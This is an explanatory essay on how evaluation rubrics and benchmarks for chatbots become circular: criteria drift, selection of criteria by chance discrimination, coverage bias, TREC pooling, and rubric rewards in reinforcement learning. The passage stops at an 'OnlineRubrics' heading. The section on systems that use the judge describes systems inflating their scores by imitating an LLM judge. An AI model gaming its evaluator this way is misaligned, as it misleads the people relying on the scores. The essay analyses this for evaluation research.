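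Some participants believed that home care was better for children but used day care or planned to. They judged the research in line with that belief, even though they presumably hoped to learn that day care was just as good. If evaluators of chatbots behave similarly, expecting A to win may be enough to make a team's criteria lean towards A, even if the team doesn't want A to win.

Tierney and colleagues note that judging evidence in light of prior beliefs can be rational. A team with good reasons to think A is better has some reason to distrust a rubric that favours B. But if the team rewrites the rubric until A wins, the score only reflects the team's prior belief and shouldn't count as further evidence for A.

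### Learning or rationalising

The person who wrote "gives examples" after reading the answers may have learned that examples help customers, or may have already liked answer A and found an acceptable-sounding reason for it. The criterion is worded the same in both cases, and the person who wrote it may not know which is true. Even a rationalisation can identify something useful.

To tell these explanations apart, the team would test whether the criterion predicts independent judgements of new outputs. It would fix the wording of "gives examples", including how many examples an answer needs, and collect new answers from both chatbots. People who had no part in writing the criterion would then rate how helpful each answer is, without knowing the criterion or which chatbot wrote it. If answers with examples get better ratings, the team has learned something about quality. If examples went with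 better ratings only in the first batch, the link was probably luck. If only the team's own members prefer the new answers with examples, the criterion describes their taste.

Testing the criteria on fresh outputs would not be enough on its own to remove the bias. In hiring, if an employer chooses "streetwise" as a criterion to favour a man, keeping it fixed can remove much of the bias, because the next streetwise applicant may be a woman. A chatbot's habits are more consistent. If chatbot A nearly always uses bullet points, a team that likes A can add "uses bullet points" as a criterion, and it will favour A in every new batch. Someone outside the team has to judge whether bullet points make the answers better.

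Independent ratings of the old outputs would not be enough either, because the best answers in that batch may have contained examples by chance.

The judges also need to know enough about the subject. The lay users in Szymanski and colleagues' study wrote no criteria about diet safety, before or after reading the outputs, so they might give high ratings to advice that a dietitian would reject. A criterion about safety needs other dietitians as judges.

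A small check can easily miss a real effect. Suppose half of the new answers contain examples, and judges approve of 60 percent of those and 40 percent of the rest. The standard error of that 20-point gap is 14 points with 50 answers and 7 points with 200. Neither Shankar and colleagues nor Szymanski and colleagues ran such a check, so their results show that criteria change after reading but not how often they improve.

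### How current tools handle revision

Recent tools accommodate criteria drift by making revision easier. *Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) presents Attune, which scores records such as essays, contracts or patient descriptions. A language model compares about a quarter of all possible pairs of records and gives reasons for each verdict. Attune then assigns scores that contradict as few verdicts as possible, with extra weight on ties. It also turns the model's reasons into a list of criteria, so the criteria come from the same records that are being scored. Users can add or remove criteria, move a record to a different score and have the whole set rescored.

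Chopra and colleagues watched eight specialists in fields such as medicine, law and education use Attune. Most accepted its criteria quickly and rarely returned to the list. Participants gave their own scores to between three and eight records, and Attune tracked how often its scores matched theirs. With five scored records, gaining or losing one match moves this accuracy figure by 20 percentage points. Participants picked these records while looking at Attune's scores, often because they disagreed with one. Users can check the figure to see whether a revision fixed the cases they noticed, but it is a poor guide to how often Attune would agree with them on other records.

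Some participants added a criterion of their own, saw that every record failed it, and took this as a sign that Attune's list was already complete. The same result could equally mean that all the records lacked something important. Chopra and colleagues acknowledge that Attune can find only qualities that the records show, so its list may be incomplete.

The researchers also compared Attune's scores with expert ratings. On 86 simulated emergency patients, Attune matched the experts' severity rating 60 percent of the time before receiving any feedback, compared with 36 percent for a handwritten prompt. On 500 student essays, the figures were 18 and 12 percent. The experts' ratings were independent, but these results don't test Attune's criteria, because Attune's initial scores come directly from the pairwise comparisons. When they added the scoring guidelines that came with each dataset, accuracy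 rose to 86 percent for the patients and 58 percent for the essays.

Chopra and colleagues call the model's reasons "post-hoc rationalizations" and advise users to treat the criteria as a way to steer the scores rather than an explanation of them. They leave it to future work to test how well the criteria generalise.

*iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026) also cites criteria drift as a reason to let users keep revising. The tool gives feedback on writing using a rubric that the user has written, and it grades that rubric against a second one that describes a good rubric. In an experiment with 36 people, the tool helped participants write better rubrics. This kind of check can catch a vague criterion, but it can't show that readers care about what a criterion measures, even when the criterion is as clear as "uses bullet points".

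Szymanski and colleagues propose doing more of the work before anyone reads an output. Experts would write detailed criteria from the prompt alone and return later, if there is money for it, to look for errors and omissions. Lay users would contribute while trying out the system. Models would write only basic criteria, and only from the prompt, because they tend to copy whatever an output contains, including its mistakes. Nobody has yet tested this plan in practice. One immediate benefit would be that a team could record when it wrote each criterion and report separate scores for those written before and after reading the outputs.

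## Is a criterion that separates the outputs a better criterion?

If every answer from both chatbots meets the criterion "answers in English", that criterion can't help the team choose between them. The team would also be paying for verdicts that provide no information. Evaluators therefore value discrimination, which in testing means how strongly a criterion separates the outputs or systems it is applied to.

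A criterion that doesn't separate the outputs in one batch can still matter. Suppose one in 200 of a chatbot's answers gives dangerous advice. A batch of 100 answers has a 61 percent chance of containing none, so "gives no dangerous advice" would often look useless. A team that dropped it wouldn't notice if the next version of the chatbot gave such advice more often.

The reverse mistake is to keep a criterion because it separates the outputs well, when the separation isn't real.

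### What goes into a measured gap

*ChatGPT's quality*, a study of physics questions written by a language model, describes questions with two simple measures that test builders use. It defines the difficulty index as the share of students who answer correctly, so a high value means an easy question. The discrimination index compares how many students in the top and bottom quarters, ranked by score on the whole test, got the question right. An evaluator can apply both measures to a rubric by treating outputs as the students and criteria as the questions.

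The measured gap between two chatbots reflects real differences, judge errors, and sampling noise. If a judge passes 90 percent of the answers that meet a criterion and 10 percent of those that don't, a real gap of 20 points will appear as 16. Judge errors can also create a gap where none exists. Suppose chatbots A and B both give examples in 45 percent of their answers, but the judge wrongly passes 20 percent of A's answers that lack examples and only 5 percent of B's. A then appears to give examples 56 percent of the time and B 48 percent, and collecting more answers won't remove this gap.

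Sampling noise can be large, though it shrinks with more answers. If ten identical chatbots each give 50 answers, and each answer has a 50% chance of meeting a criterion, the highest and lowest pass rates will be about 22 percentage points apart on average.

The discrimination index is also biased because each question counts towards the total used to sort the students. If a rubric had ten criteria and every verdict were a coin toss, outputs in the top quarter would still meet any given criterion 39 percentage points more often than those in the bottom quarter, because meeting it helped them reach the top quarter. With 45 questions, the number in the physics study, the bias would be about 19 points. Leaving a question out of the total when measuring its own discrimination removes this bias, but picking the questions with the highest values still favours those that scored well by luck.

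### Cureton's random test

In 1950 the psychologist Edward Cureton published a short paper called "Validity, Reliability, and Baloney". His test items were numbered tags. He shook them and threw them on a table once for each student, and scored each tag by which side landed up. He kept the tags whose scores agreed best with the students' grades, then validated the test on the same students. The psychologist Hal Pashler described the paper in a letter that Gelman (2009) published in *A longstanding principle in statistics*. According to Pashler, Cureton asked what to make of a validation measure computed from the same data used to choose the items.

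Random questions can seem to predict grades. Suppose a class of 30 students answers 100 questions by tossing coins. The correlation between any one question and the students' grades is zero on average, but in a class this small it has a standard deviation of about 0.19. The test builder keeps the 20 questions with the highest correlations, which average about 0.26.

None of these questions predicts grades well by itself. Adding them up makes the test look much better, because all 20 happen to lean the same way. Measured in standard deviations, the part of the total score that follows grades is 20 × 0.26, or 5.2. The rest of each question is noise unrelated to grades or to the other questions, so much of it cancels, leaving about 4.3. The correlation between total score and grades is then roughly

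5.2 / √(5.2² + 4.3²) = 0.77

The expected correlation is zero on a new class. The five-criterion rubric that favoured one of two identical chatbots looked convincing for the same reason.

Test builders responded with cross-validation, choosing items with one group of examinees and checking them on another. *Gulliksen's pool*, which presents a tool for finding bad questionnaire items, recommends splitting a large sample, using one part to identify bad items and the other to check the result. The tool also calculates a confidence interval for each item and flags the item only if the whole interval is outside the acceptable range, so a few odd responses are less likely to get an item rejected.

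*Dimensionality and predictive validity of the HAM-Nat* cross-validates a science test for medical school applicants. The researchers took the 33 questions that correlated most with students' later success in one sample, a method they call "pragmatic or opportunistic item selection". They then tested the resulting scale on a second sample, where they expected it to predict less well. *The Behavioural Reflection Test* (2026) also uses separate samples to develop a test of whether people override a tempting wrong answer. The researchers dropped questions with poor discrimination after a pilot, then measured the internal consistency of the remaining questions in a different group of people.

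Pashler saw the same problem in brain imaging and wrote, "Just swap voxels for items". He was one of the researchers behind the 2009 dispute over brain activity and personality. Their *Reply to comments on "Puzzlingly high correlations in fMRI studies"* (Vul, Harris and colleagues, 2009) describes a reanalysis in which cross-validation reduced a correlation from about 0.81 to 0.56, and the share of variation explained from 66 to 31 percent. The reanalysis used separate scanning runs from the same people, and Vul and colleagues accept that a check on different people might be stricter.

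The right way to check a rubric also depends on the claim. New answers from A and B are enough to test whether a criterion separates those two chatbots. Testing whether it separates chatbots in general requires chatbots whose answers weren't used to choose it.

Even a result that holds up on new people may not mean much. In *A valid and reliable measure of nothing*, 400 people answered a questionnaire about intelligence in which the nonsense word "gavagai" replaced the word "intelligence". Their answers to the different items still agreed closely. Chatbots might also differ consistently on criteria that have nothing to do with quality.

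### Item response theory

A question's discrimination index depends on who takes the test. A very hard question might separate the best students in a strong class but nobody in a weak one. Item response theory tries to describe the question separately from the people answering it. Applied to a rubric, it gives each output a quality *z*, and each criterion a difficulty *b* and a discrimination *a*:

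P(output meets criterion) = *F*(*a*(*z* − *b*))

Here *F* is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. Difficulty is therefore the quality at which an output has a 50% chance of passing, and discrimination controls how quickly that chance changes with quality near that point.

Suppose *F* is the cumulative normal distribution. An output one unit above the criterion's difficulty passes 84 percent of the time if *a* is 1, and 98 percent if *a* is 2. An output one unit below passes 16 percent of the time if *a* is 1, and 2 percent if *a* is 2. Outputs three units above the difficulty pass more than 99 percent of the time for either value of *a*, so even a criterion with high discrimination can't separate two excellent outputs if it is too easy for them.

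Nobody can observe *z*, *a* or *b* directly. One way to estimate them is to guess each criterion's difficulty and discrimination, then find the quality of each output that best explains its verdicts. The next step holds those qualities fixed and finds the difficulties and discriminations that best explain the same verdicts, and the two steps then repeat. Each criterion helps determine the quality scores used to estimate its own discrimination, so estimates from a short rubric can have a bias like the one in the discrimination index.

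*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) uses this model to train language models by reinforcement learning. The language model being trained produces eight outputs for each prompt, and GPT-5.5 judges them against a rubric for that prompt. Eight outputs are too few to estimate each criterion's difficulty and discrimination reliably, so a separate neural network predicts both from the wording of the prompt and the criterion. The reward for an output is the quality value that best explains GPT-5.5's verdicts on it, with a preference for values near the average.

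The verdicts on these rollouts also update the network, so the same data help fit the criteria and score the outputs. The reward calculation holds the criteria's parameters fixed, and the update reuses the resulting quality estimates. This suggests that a batch of verdicts changes the parameters for later batches but does not change its own rewards. The method can also pull discriminations towards 1, which limits how far a chance pattern can move them. A second version freezes the network during training, so the rollouts it scores do not affect the parameters.

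Yazdani and colleagues tested the frozen network by hiding one verdict at a time and predicting it from the rollout's other verdicts. They measured how often a randomly chosen pass received a higher prediction than a randomly chosen fail, so guessing would score 50 percent. The full model scored 79.5 percent on average across four datasets. A simpler version that gave every criterion the same discrimination scored 79.4 percent and did slightly better on one dataset. A prediction from the text alone scored 74.1 percent. The other verdicts therefore improved the predictions, but estimating a separate discrimination for each criterion added almost nothing in this test and 0.7 points in another of their comparisons.

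The model also assumes that all the criteria in a rubric reflect one shared quality. If thorough, friendly answers are slightly more likely to contain dangerous advice, a safety criterion won't reflect that quality. The model would give it low discrimination, and so little influence on the reward, even though a dietitian might consider it the most important one.

### Benchmarks that separate models

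Benchmark builders also use discrimination to judge whole sets of questions. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Arena-Hard-Auto, a set of 500 prompts for comparing chatbots, and measured its separability, the percentage of pairs of models whose confidence intervals don't overlap. Among 20 leading models at the time, Arena-Hard-Auto separated 87.4 percent of pairs, and the older MT-Bench separated 22.6 percent.

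Li and colleagues selected the benchmark's prompts without using the models' answers to them. GPT-4-Turbo scored 200,000 user prompts for qualities such as specificity and complexity, and they drew the final 500 from high-scoring topics. They then measured separability on the same 20 models that the benchmark ranked, which isn't circular because they hadn't kept prompts for separating those models. However, the 20 included a version of GPT-4-Turbo, so one ranked model was closely related to the model used to select the prompts.

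A benchmark can have high separability and still put models in the wrong order. Li and colleagues showed this by comparing 250 prompts filtered by their method with 250 random prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The table also gives their measure of agreement with human votes. This measure adds a point for each pair of models that both rankings put in the same order with confidence, subtracts a point for each pair they put in opposite orders with confidence, and averages over all pairs.

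| WildChat prompts | Pairs separated | Agreement with human votes |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 86.7% | 88.6% |
| Random | 75.6% | 36.4% |

The random prompts separated three-quarters of the pairs but agreed much less with people. Li and colleagues therefore recommend using separability together with measures of agreement.

Separability also depends on the amount of data and which models are compared. *Constructing Domain-Specific Evaluation Sets for LLM-as-a-judge* (2024) reports 100 percent separability for the voting site Chatbot Arena, while Li and colleagues had found 85.8 percent with another set of models. The later paper suggests that Chatbot Arena reached 100 percent partly because it had more votes, which narrow confidence intervals. Enough votes will eventually separate two models that differ by a trivial amount.

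Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, tested whether benchmarks that separate models well also help developers choose training data. Developers often train small models on different datasets, then train a large model on the dataset that scored best. They measured how often small models' scores put pairs of the 25 datasets tested in the same order as larger models' scores did. They also calculated a signal-to-noise ratio for each benchmark. Signal is the gap between the best and worst models' scores, and noise is how much one model's score varies between versions saved near the end of training, with both divided by the average score.

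Benchmarks with a higher signal-to-noise ratio were better at predicting which dataset would work best for larger models, with a correlation of 0.79. Signal alone did not predict this well, so a wide spread of scores is not enough reason to choose a benchmark. Noise also still affects the ratio. If 25 models were equally good and their scores varied only by this noise, the ratio would average about 3.9, because the best and worst of 25 random draws are usually about that many standard deviations apart.

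The strongest case for discrimination comes from a change Heineman and colleagues made to benchmark scoring. When they counted correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the ratio was 1.2, and small models' scores predicted which dataset was better 46 percent of the time, about as often as a coin toss. When they instead measured the probability a model gave to the correct answer, the ratio rose to 7.0 and the success rate to 76.7 percent. The same change improved predictions on 90 percent of the benchmarks, so the gain on GSM8K is unlikely to be luck.

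Heineman and colleagues have weaker evidence for pruning benchmarks. They ranked the subjects in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by signal-to-noise ratio and added them one at a time, starting with the highest. A set of 16 subjects improved decisions by 2.6 percentage points over the full test. On another benchmark, a set of six improved them by 5 points. The researchers describe no held-out models for this experiment, so the test seems to have included the models used to choose the subjects. The larger models' results are some outside check, but the gains could be smaller with new models, especially if the researchers picked the set sizes after seeing the results.

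They also found that pruning tends to remove faulty questions. Of the 20 MMLU subjects where at least 5 percent of questions have wrong answer keys, 10 were among the 20 subjects with the lowest ratios. MMLU has 57 subjects, so chance alone would produce an overlap of about seven on average, and an overlap of 10 or more about one time in 13.

### Near misses with a known answer

A gap between two chatbots' scores can't show by itself whether the rubric has detected a real difference in quality. Chen, Maiga and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation*, avoid this problem by making one answer worse on purpose. They start with a physician-reviewed reference answer to a medical question and have GPT-4.1 introduce one clinically important error, such as removing a warning sign or making an urgent problem sound less urgent. The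 rest of the answer stays the same.

A good rubric should score the original answer higher than the damaged one. A criterion unrelated to the error will favour the damaged answer as often as the original by chance, so noise can't produce a high success rate. The two answers also have nearly the same style and length, so a judge has fewer irrelevant differences to react to. The rubrics in this study were based on the medical question, with or without published evidence, so neither answer could influence them.

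The table shows how often the judge preferred each answer, and the average score difference in favour of the original.

| Rubric | Original preferred | Tie | Damaged answer preferred | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.5% | 78.7% | 2.8% | 0.8 |
| Same general rubric for every question | 27.8% | 70.4% | 1.8% | 1.9 |
| Written by GPT-4o | 30.4% | 68.6% | 1.0% | 5.0 |
| Chen and colleagues' method | 38.2% | 61.8% | 0% | 8.7 |

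Chen and colleagues count the larger score difference as a sign of a better rubric, but that measure is hard to interpret. A score is the sum of points across criteria, each worth from −10 to 10. Doubling every weight would double the average difference without catching any more errors. On AUROC, a measure of ranking accuracy that ignores the scale of the scores, their method and GPT-4o's rubrics were almost equal, at 0.977 and 0.975. The new method was 7.8 percentage points ahead on the share of original answers preferred, which is easier to compare. It still missed the planted error in more than 60 percent of pairs.

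Another test gives better evidence that the rubrics are useful. A small language model revised its answers using feedback based on different rubrics, and a judge scored the results with criteria written by physicians. Scores rose from 59.0 to 68.2 percent with Chen and colleagues' rubrics, and to 65.7 percent with GPT-4o's. Yet the physicians' criteria supported only 29 percent of the requirements in Chen and colleagues' rubrics. Some of the others may be useful points that the physicians left out, but a rubric can catch planted errors and still contain many requirements that don't matter.

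Planted errors are also simpler than the differences between real chatbots. One chatbot may be more accurate while the other explains better, and a near-miss test can't show how to weigh the two. GPT-4.1 both planted the errors and judged the answers, so the results may overstate how well the rubrics would catch other kinds of mistakes.

The chatbot team could run a similar test by changing the return period in a correct answer from 30 days to 60. If the rubric gives both versions the same score, it has missed an error that would matter to customers, however well it separates A from B. The team would have to set some of these pairs aside while revising the rubric, or it could end up with criteria that catch only the errors it planted.

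## Which systems gain when some systems' outputs supply the criteria?

Suppose customers ask two chatbots, A and B, to explain a shop's returns policy. The answers share 15 correct facts, and each includes 3 more that the other leaves out, so neither is better. A team turns each fact in A's answer into a criterion and grades both chatbots. A meets all 18 criteria, while B meets 15, or 83 percent. If the team had used both answers, the rubric would have had 21 criteria and each chatbot would have met 18.

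This error is coverage bias. Criteria drawn from one system's outputs cover what that system includes but miss what it leaves out. Unlike the gaps that selection produces from noise, this bias doesn't shrink as the team adds data. With 1,000 customer questions and a rubric drawn from A's answer to each, B would still score 83 percent, and the small standard error would make A's lead look more certain.

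Coverage bias can also rank the worse system first. If B gave 6 extra facts instead of 3, A would still score 100 percent and B 83 percent on the rubric drawn from A's answer. But on a rubric with all 24 facts, A would score 75 percent and B 88 percent.

Part of the gap may still be luck. Two copies of the same chatbot would produce a similar gap if each independently mentioned any given fact five times out of six. The first copy would meet every criterion drawn from its own answer, and the second would meet 83 percent. A new answer from the first copy would also score 83 percent, so the gap would disappear. But if A always mentions the free returns label and B never does, A will keep that advantage however many new answers the team collects.

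Adding B's answer to the rubric is fair to A and B, but not to a chatbot whose answer wasn't used. The table includes such a chatbot, C, which gives the 15 shared facts and 3 of its own.

| Answers used for the rubric | Criteria | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 100% | 83% | 83% |
| A and B | 21 | 86% | 86% | 71% |
| A, B and C | 24 | 75% | 75% | 75% |

C's score is one-sixth lower than that of any chatbot that contributed to the rubric. Adding more chatbots like these wouldn't change that ratio unless one of them gave C's extra facts.

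### Pooling and the leave-one-out test

Search engine researchers have measured this problem for decades. To compare systems, they need to know which documents are relevant to each test query, or topic, but nobody can read a million documents for every topic. TREC, an annual series of evaluation workshops that began in 1992, uses a method called pooling. Each participating system submits a ranked list of documents, the organisers merge the top of every list (often the first 100 documents), and human assessors judge only those. Every other document counts as irrelevant. A later system gets no credit for finding a relevant document outside the pool, which is the same problem C has.

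Zobel's *How Reliable Are the Results of Large-Scale Information Retrieval Experiments?* (1998) estimated how much lower a new system would score. The test takes one participating system, removes the relevant documents that only this system contributed, and scores it again as if it had never taken part. *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections* (Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues, 2007) reports that the average change was 0.5 percent on the TREC-5 collection and 2.2 percent on TREC-3. A stricter version removes everything that only one research group contributed. With this version, the change was 0.8 and 1.1 percent on two later collections, but 6.3 and 8.0 percent on two where systems searched across languages.

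Researchers accepted the smaller figures because using different assessors or topics can also change scores by a percent or two. TREC summarized Zobel's study as showing that TREC's main collections were not biased against systems outside the pool, even though assessors had missed relevant documents.

The same test works on a rubric, but evaluators should rescore every system, not just the one they leave out. In the rubric built from A and B, removing A's three unique facts lowers A's score only from 86 to 83 percent but raises B's from 86 to 100 percent, turning a tie into a 17-point gap.

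Buckley and colleagues found a much larger effect in a 2005 collection of about a million news articles. Most systems searched for the words in a topic's title, but one that Buckley had entered used words from documents judged relevant to the same topics in an older collection. It contributed 2,750 documents to the pool, of which 405 were relevant and had come from no other system. Its score was 0.266 on a scale from 0 to 1, and would have been 0.202 without those 405 documents, a loss that Buckley and colleagues put at 23 percent. The average loss across all the systems was 3.2 percent.

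The new collection had about twice as many documents as the older one, but the organisers took only the top 55 from each list. Articles containing the title words filled most of those places. On average, a title word appeared in 72 percent of the documents that assessors judged relevant, compared with 59 percent for the same topics in the older collection. The share was higher in the new collection for 48 of the 50 topics. Buckley and colleagues concluded that the pool had left out relevant articles with fewer title words.

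The leave-one-out test can miss a bias that all the contributing systems share, because removing one system changes little when the others find the same documents. On a collection of 25 million web pages, the average loss in score was only 3.9 percent in 2005, yet a title word appeared in 90 percent of the documents judged relevant. Buckley and colleagues considered this collection suitable for comparing systems that emphasise title words, but not for judging other systems.

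But a high share of title words doesn't prove that documents are missing. On a smaller web collection, the share was 85 percent. Buckley and colleagues searched that collection with another unusual system and had an assessor judge 15 new documents per topic. On average, fewer than one per topic was relevant.

The chatbot team could run a similar check. Someone who hasn't seen either chatbot's answer would write their own answer from the returns policy, and the team would count the important facts in it that the rubric lacks. This could reveal facts that both chatbots omit, which comparing A with B can't do.

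### Nuggets

TREC also evaluates systems that write long reports with citations. Evaluators list the pieces of information a good report should contain, called nuggets, and score each report by the share it covers. The returns-policy rubric is a small set of nuggets.

*DoGMaTiQ* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to write nuggets without using the reports. A language model summarises each source document and uses the summary to write up to six questions with answers. The program then merges questions that mean the same thing and keeps 20 per topic. Because no report supplies a criterion, no system should gain the advantage that A had.

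Systems that used Crucible still gained an advantage. Li and colleagues tested the method on 59 sets of reports covering 16 topics, and ten of those sets came from systems that used Crucible. Crucible, described in *Incorporating Q&A Nuggets into Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), used a Llama model to write its own nuggets and to decide from them what a report should include. When a Llama model also wrote the nuggets for the evaluation, those ten systems received highly inflated scores. The likely reason is that models of the same kind generate similar questions about the same topic, so Crucible's nuggets could match the evaluation criteria without access to them.

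Li and colleagues also used Kendall's tau to compare the resulting rankings with one based on human-written nuggets. Tau is 1 if two rankings order every pair of systems the same way and −1 if they order every pair in opposite ways. It was 0.734 when Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the nuggets and 0.319 when Llama did. Ignoring ties, the rankings agreed on about 87 percent of pairs for Claude's nuggets and 66 percent for Llama's.

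Li and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to circularity, but Claude may also have written better nuggets. They found that Llama's nuggets were less tailored to the person asking for the report. Rankings based on either model's nuggets had a tau of 0.505 against a ranking in which people wrote the nuggets and graded the reports, although Claude's nuggets were better at ordering the top systems. Li and colleagues expect that a version of Crucible running on Claude would do unusually well on Claude's nuggets. Testing this would help separate the two explanations, because better nuggets shouldn't favour systems that use the model that wrote them.

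Other evaluators want people to write nuggets while reading outputs, because experts find it hard to list everything that matters from scratch. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Dietz, 2026) presents a tool in which an expert highlights useful passages or takes notes, and a language model turns each highlight or note into a nugget. Dietz warns that experts may prefer content from a system they already favour, and recommends hiding the systems' names and showing outputs in random order.

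If experts read the outputs in a different random order for each topic, no system will consistently benefit from being read first. But changing the order can't add a fact that is missing from all the outputs. The tool also lets experts adjust the weights after checking whether the ranking matches their own view of the systems. If they adjust the weights until it does, the criteria will favor the systems they already preferred.

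### Systems that use the judge

Developers can also put the judge inside the system. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, simulated this using Umbrela, a language-model judge that grades how relevant a text is to a query, and 60 search systems from TREC 2024. They first ranked the original systems twice, once by Umbrela's grades and once by human grades. The two rankings disagreed on about 8 percent of pairs of systems, with a tau of 0.84.

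They then reordered each system's search results by Umbrela's grades, highest first, and scored the systems again. Disagreement with human grades rose to 18 percent of pairs, and tau fell to 0.63. Among the top 20 systems, tau was only 0.44, meaning disagreement on about 28 percent of pairs. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 with Umbrela's grades but between 0.68 and 0.72 with human grades.

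This is close to a worst case, because Dietz and colleagues used the same grades to reorder the results and to score them. A developer who ran a similar judge separately would get somewhat different grades, so the inflation would probably be smaller. One of the original systems contained a language-model judge, and it scored 0.81 on Umbrela's grades and 0.63 on human grades, but a single system is weak evidence of the usual effect.

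Reordering the results also improved the systems' scores under the human grades. In *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, Dietz of the University of New Hampshire argues that developers should therefore be free to use judges this way, but that doing so harms later evaluations. A judge may agree well with people when few systems use it, but once many do, its scores increasingly reflect how closely a system imitates the judge.

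Dietz compares this to defining the relevant documents as the top 20 results from BM25, a standard keyword search method. BM25 would get a perfect score, just as A did when its own answer defined the rubric. The chatbot team could fix its rubric by adding the facts A left out, but a longer list of criteria wouldn't help if the systems could predict the whole list.

Dietz argues that using several judges or varying their instructions gives limited protection, because developers can build the same judges and instructions into their systems. Dietz proposes collecting new human judgments of the current systems in every round, because developers can train systems on old human judgments too.

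### When the contributors lose

A system can also score lower because its outputs helped supply the criteria. Dietz's tool lets experts list errors that a report should avoid as well as facts it should include. An expert who reads mostly A's answers will list mostly A's errors, so B may make different errors without losing points.

Benchmark builders similarly put some models at a disadvantage to others when they keep only questions that those models got wrong. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions written by experts, used this kind of filter, which makes a benchmark harder.

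Suppose models C and D can each answer 600 of 1,000 candidate questions, including 450 that both can answer. A benchmark builder keeps only the 400 questions that C fails. D can answer 150 of those, so it scores 38 percent while C scores zero, although they did equally well on the full set. Filtering with both models would leave 250 questions and give both zero. A third model of the same overall ability would probably answer some of those and appear much better than C and D.

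How much of this disadvantage lasts depends on why C failed. If C can't answer the questions, it will fail again. If it has a 60 percent chance of answering any question correctly, it will score about 60 percent on the same 400 questions when retested, without having improved. Real models fall between these two cases, so a small rise from zero on a benchmark filtered this way is poor evidence of progress.

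TREC's 2005 news collection has 50 topics, which the organisers chose from an earlier set of 249 because past systems had done badly on them. This suited a project on difficult searches, but the scores would be a poor guide to how those past systems compare with new ones on ordinary searches.

Gwiazda, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *TimeSeriesExamAgent*, use a filter that may help GPT-4o. Their program writes templates for questions about data such as heart recordings and share prices. GPT-4o and the weaker GPT-4o-mini each answer the same three questions from a template, and the program discards the template if GPT-4o-mini does better. It keeps templates on which both models do poorly.

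Gwiazda and colleagues say that this filter doesn't affect the ranking of other models. But GPT-4o is also one of the six models they go on to test, and the filter removes only templates on which it lost to GPT-4o-mini. With only three questions per template, the result on each one also depends heavily on chance. If both models independently answered 45 percent of questions correctly, GPT-4o-mini would win on 34 percent of templates. After those templates were removed, GPT-4o would average 57 percent on the same three questions from each remaining template, and GPT-4o-mini would average 33 percent.

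New questions from the same templates would remove that chance gap, but GPT-4o could keep a smaller advantage if the filter had removed topics on which it really was weak. GPT-4o averaged 44 percent and came fifth of the six models, so the filter didn't take it near the top. Also testing the models on the discarded templates would show whether the filter helped GPT-4o at all.

### Criteria from human work

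A person's output can also supply the criteria. *FinProBench* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares AI agents with professionals on 20 financial tasks, such as writing a fund's quarterly report. Each task comes with a real document written by someone in that job. Wang and colleagues use this document to write a detailed rubric, and they check that the rubric distinguishes the document from worse alternatives. They describe a human win on such a rubric as "close to tautological" and don't use it to compare people with AI.

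The rubric for that comparison is based on other professionals' documents of the same type, with at least 20 collected for each job. It includes the standards that appeared in at least 60 percent of those documents. Four language models then graded the human documents and the work of three AI agents.

| Author | Tasks won | Average score | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 8 of 20 | 73.7 | ±5.2 points |
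| Claude Code | 7 of 20 | 69.6 | ±7.0 points |
| Codex | 3 of 20 | 70.3 | ±5.9 points |
| Qoder | 2 of 20 | 70.2 | ±4.6 points |

The margins of error overlap, and Wang and colleagues don't claim that the professionals' lead is statistically significant. Comparing them task by task would be a better test, because all four worked on the same 20 tasks.

Excluding the document being graded removes its direct advantage, but people as a group still supplied all the criteria, so Wang and colleagues go too far in saying that no system is favoured by construction. If AI agents often included a useful calculation that professionals rarely do, it would appear in fewer than 60 percent of the human documents and earn no credit under the rubric. The professionals did best on structure, accuracy of data, compliance and presentation, while Qoder did best on depth of analysis and disclosure of risks. Some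 of the human lead may come from following the profession's conventions. Employers may value those conventions, in which case rewarding them is reasonable.

Using human documents to write rubrics can also improve coverage, mainly in specialised jobs. Wang and colleagues tested how well rubrics covered standards taken from documents they had set aside. In 30 jobs whose documents are common online, rubrics based on human work covered 90.7 percent of these standards, and rubrics written from the task description alone covered 89.2 percent. In 27 more specialised jobs, the figures were 99.1 and 78.0 percent.

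The 21-point difference on documents not used to build the rubrics is hard to explain by luck in choosing the documents. But the standards in this test also came from human documents, so the test favours rubrics built from human work. It shows that a task description leaves out much of what specialists usually do, but not how much of that makes a document better. Wang and colleagues had no independent professionals judge the results. If such professionals rated the results blind and without the rubric, they could credit useful work that it leaves out.

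## What do reward pipelines reward when criteria come from the rollouts being scored?

In the examples so far, a circular rubric has produced a misleading score but has not changed the chatbots. Developers also use rubric scores to train language models, and a mistake in the rubric can then change how a model answers.

The training method is reinforcement learning. The model being trained, called the policy, writes several responses, called rollouts, to the same prompt. A judge grades each rollout against a rubric, and the score becomes its reward. Training then makes high-reward rollouts more likely and low-reward ones less likely. For mathematics, a program can check the answer and supply the reward. Rubrics let developers use the same method for tasks such as medical advice, where no program can check the answer.

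A widely used version, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), compares each rollout only with the others for the same prompt. If *R*<sub>i</sub> is the reward of rollout *i*, its group-relative advantage is

*A*<sub>i</sub> = (*R*<sub>i</sub> − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes a rollout more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if negative. A criterion that every rollout meets adds the same amount to every reward, so it doesn't affect the advantages. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the rewards. If seven rollouts score 0.90 and one scores 0.89, the advantages are as large as if the scores had been 1 and 0.

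The model therefore learns nothing from a rubric once all its rollouts meet every criterion. Developers need criteria on which the current rollouts differ, and the easiest way to find some is to read those rollouts. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) call such criteria "comparative-discriminative" in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*. Some methods learn them from pairs of responses that people have ranked, but the methods below need no human ranking.

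### OnlineRubrics

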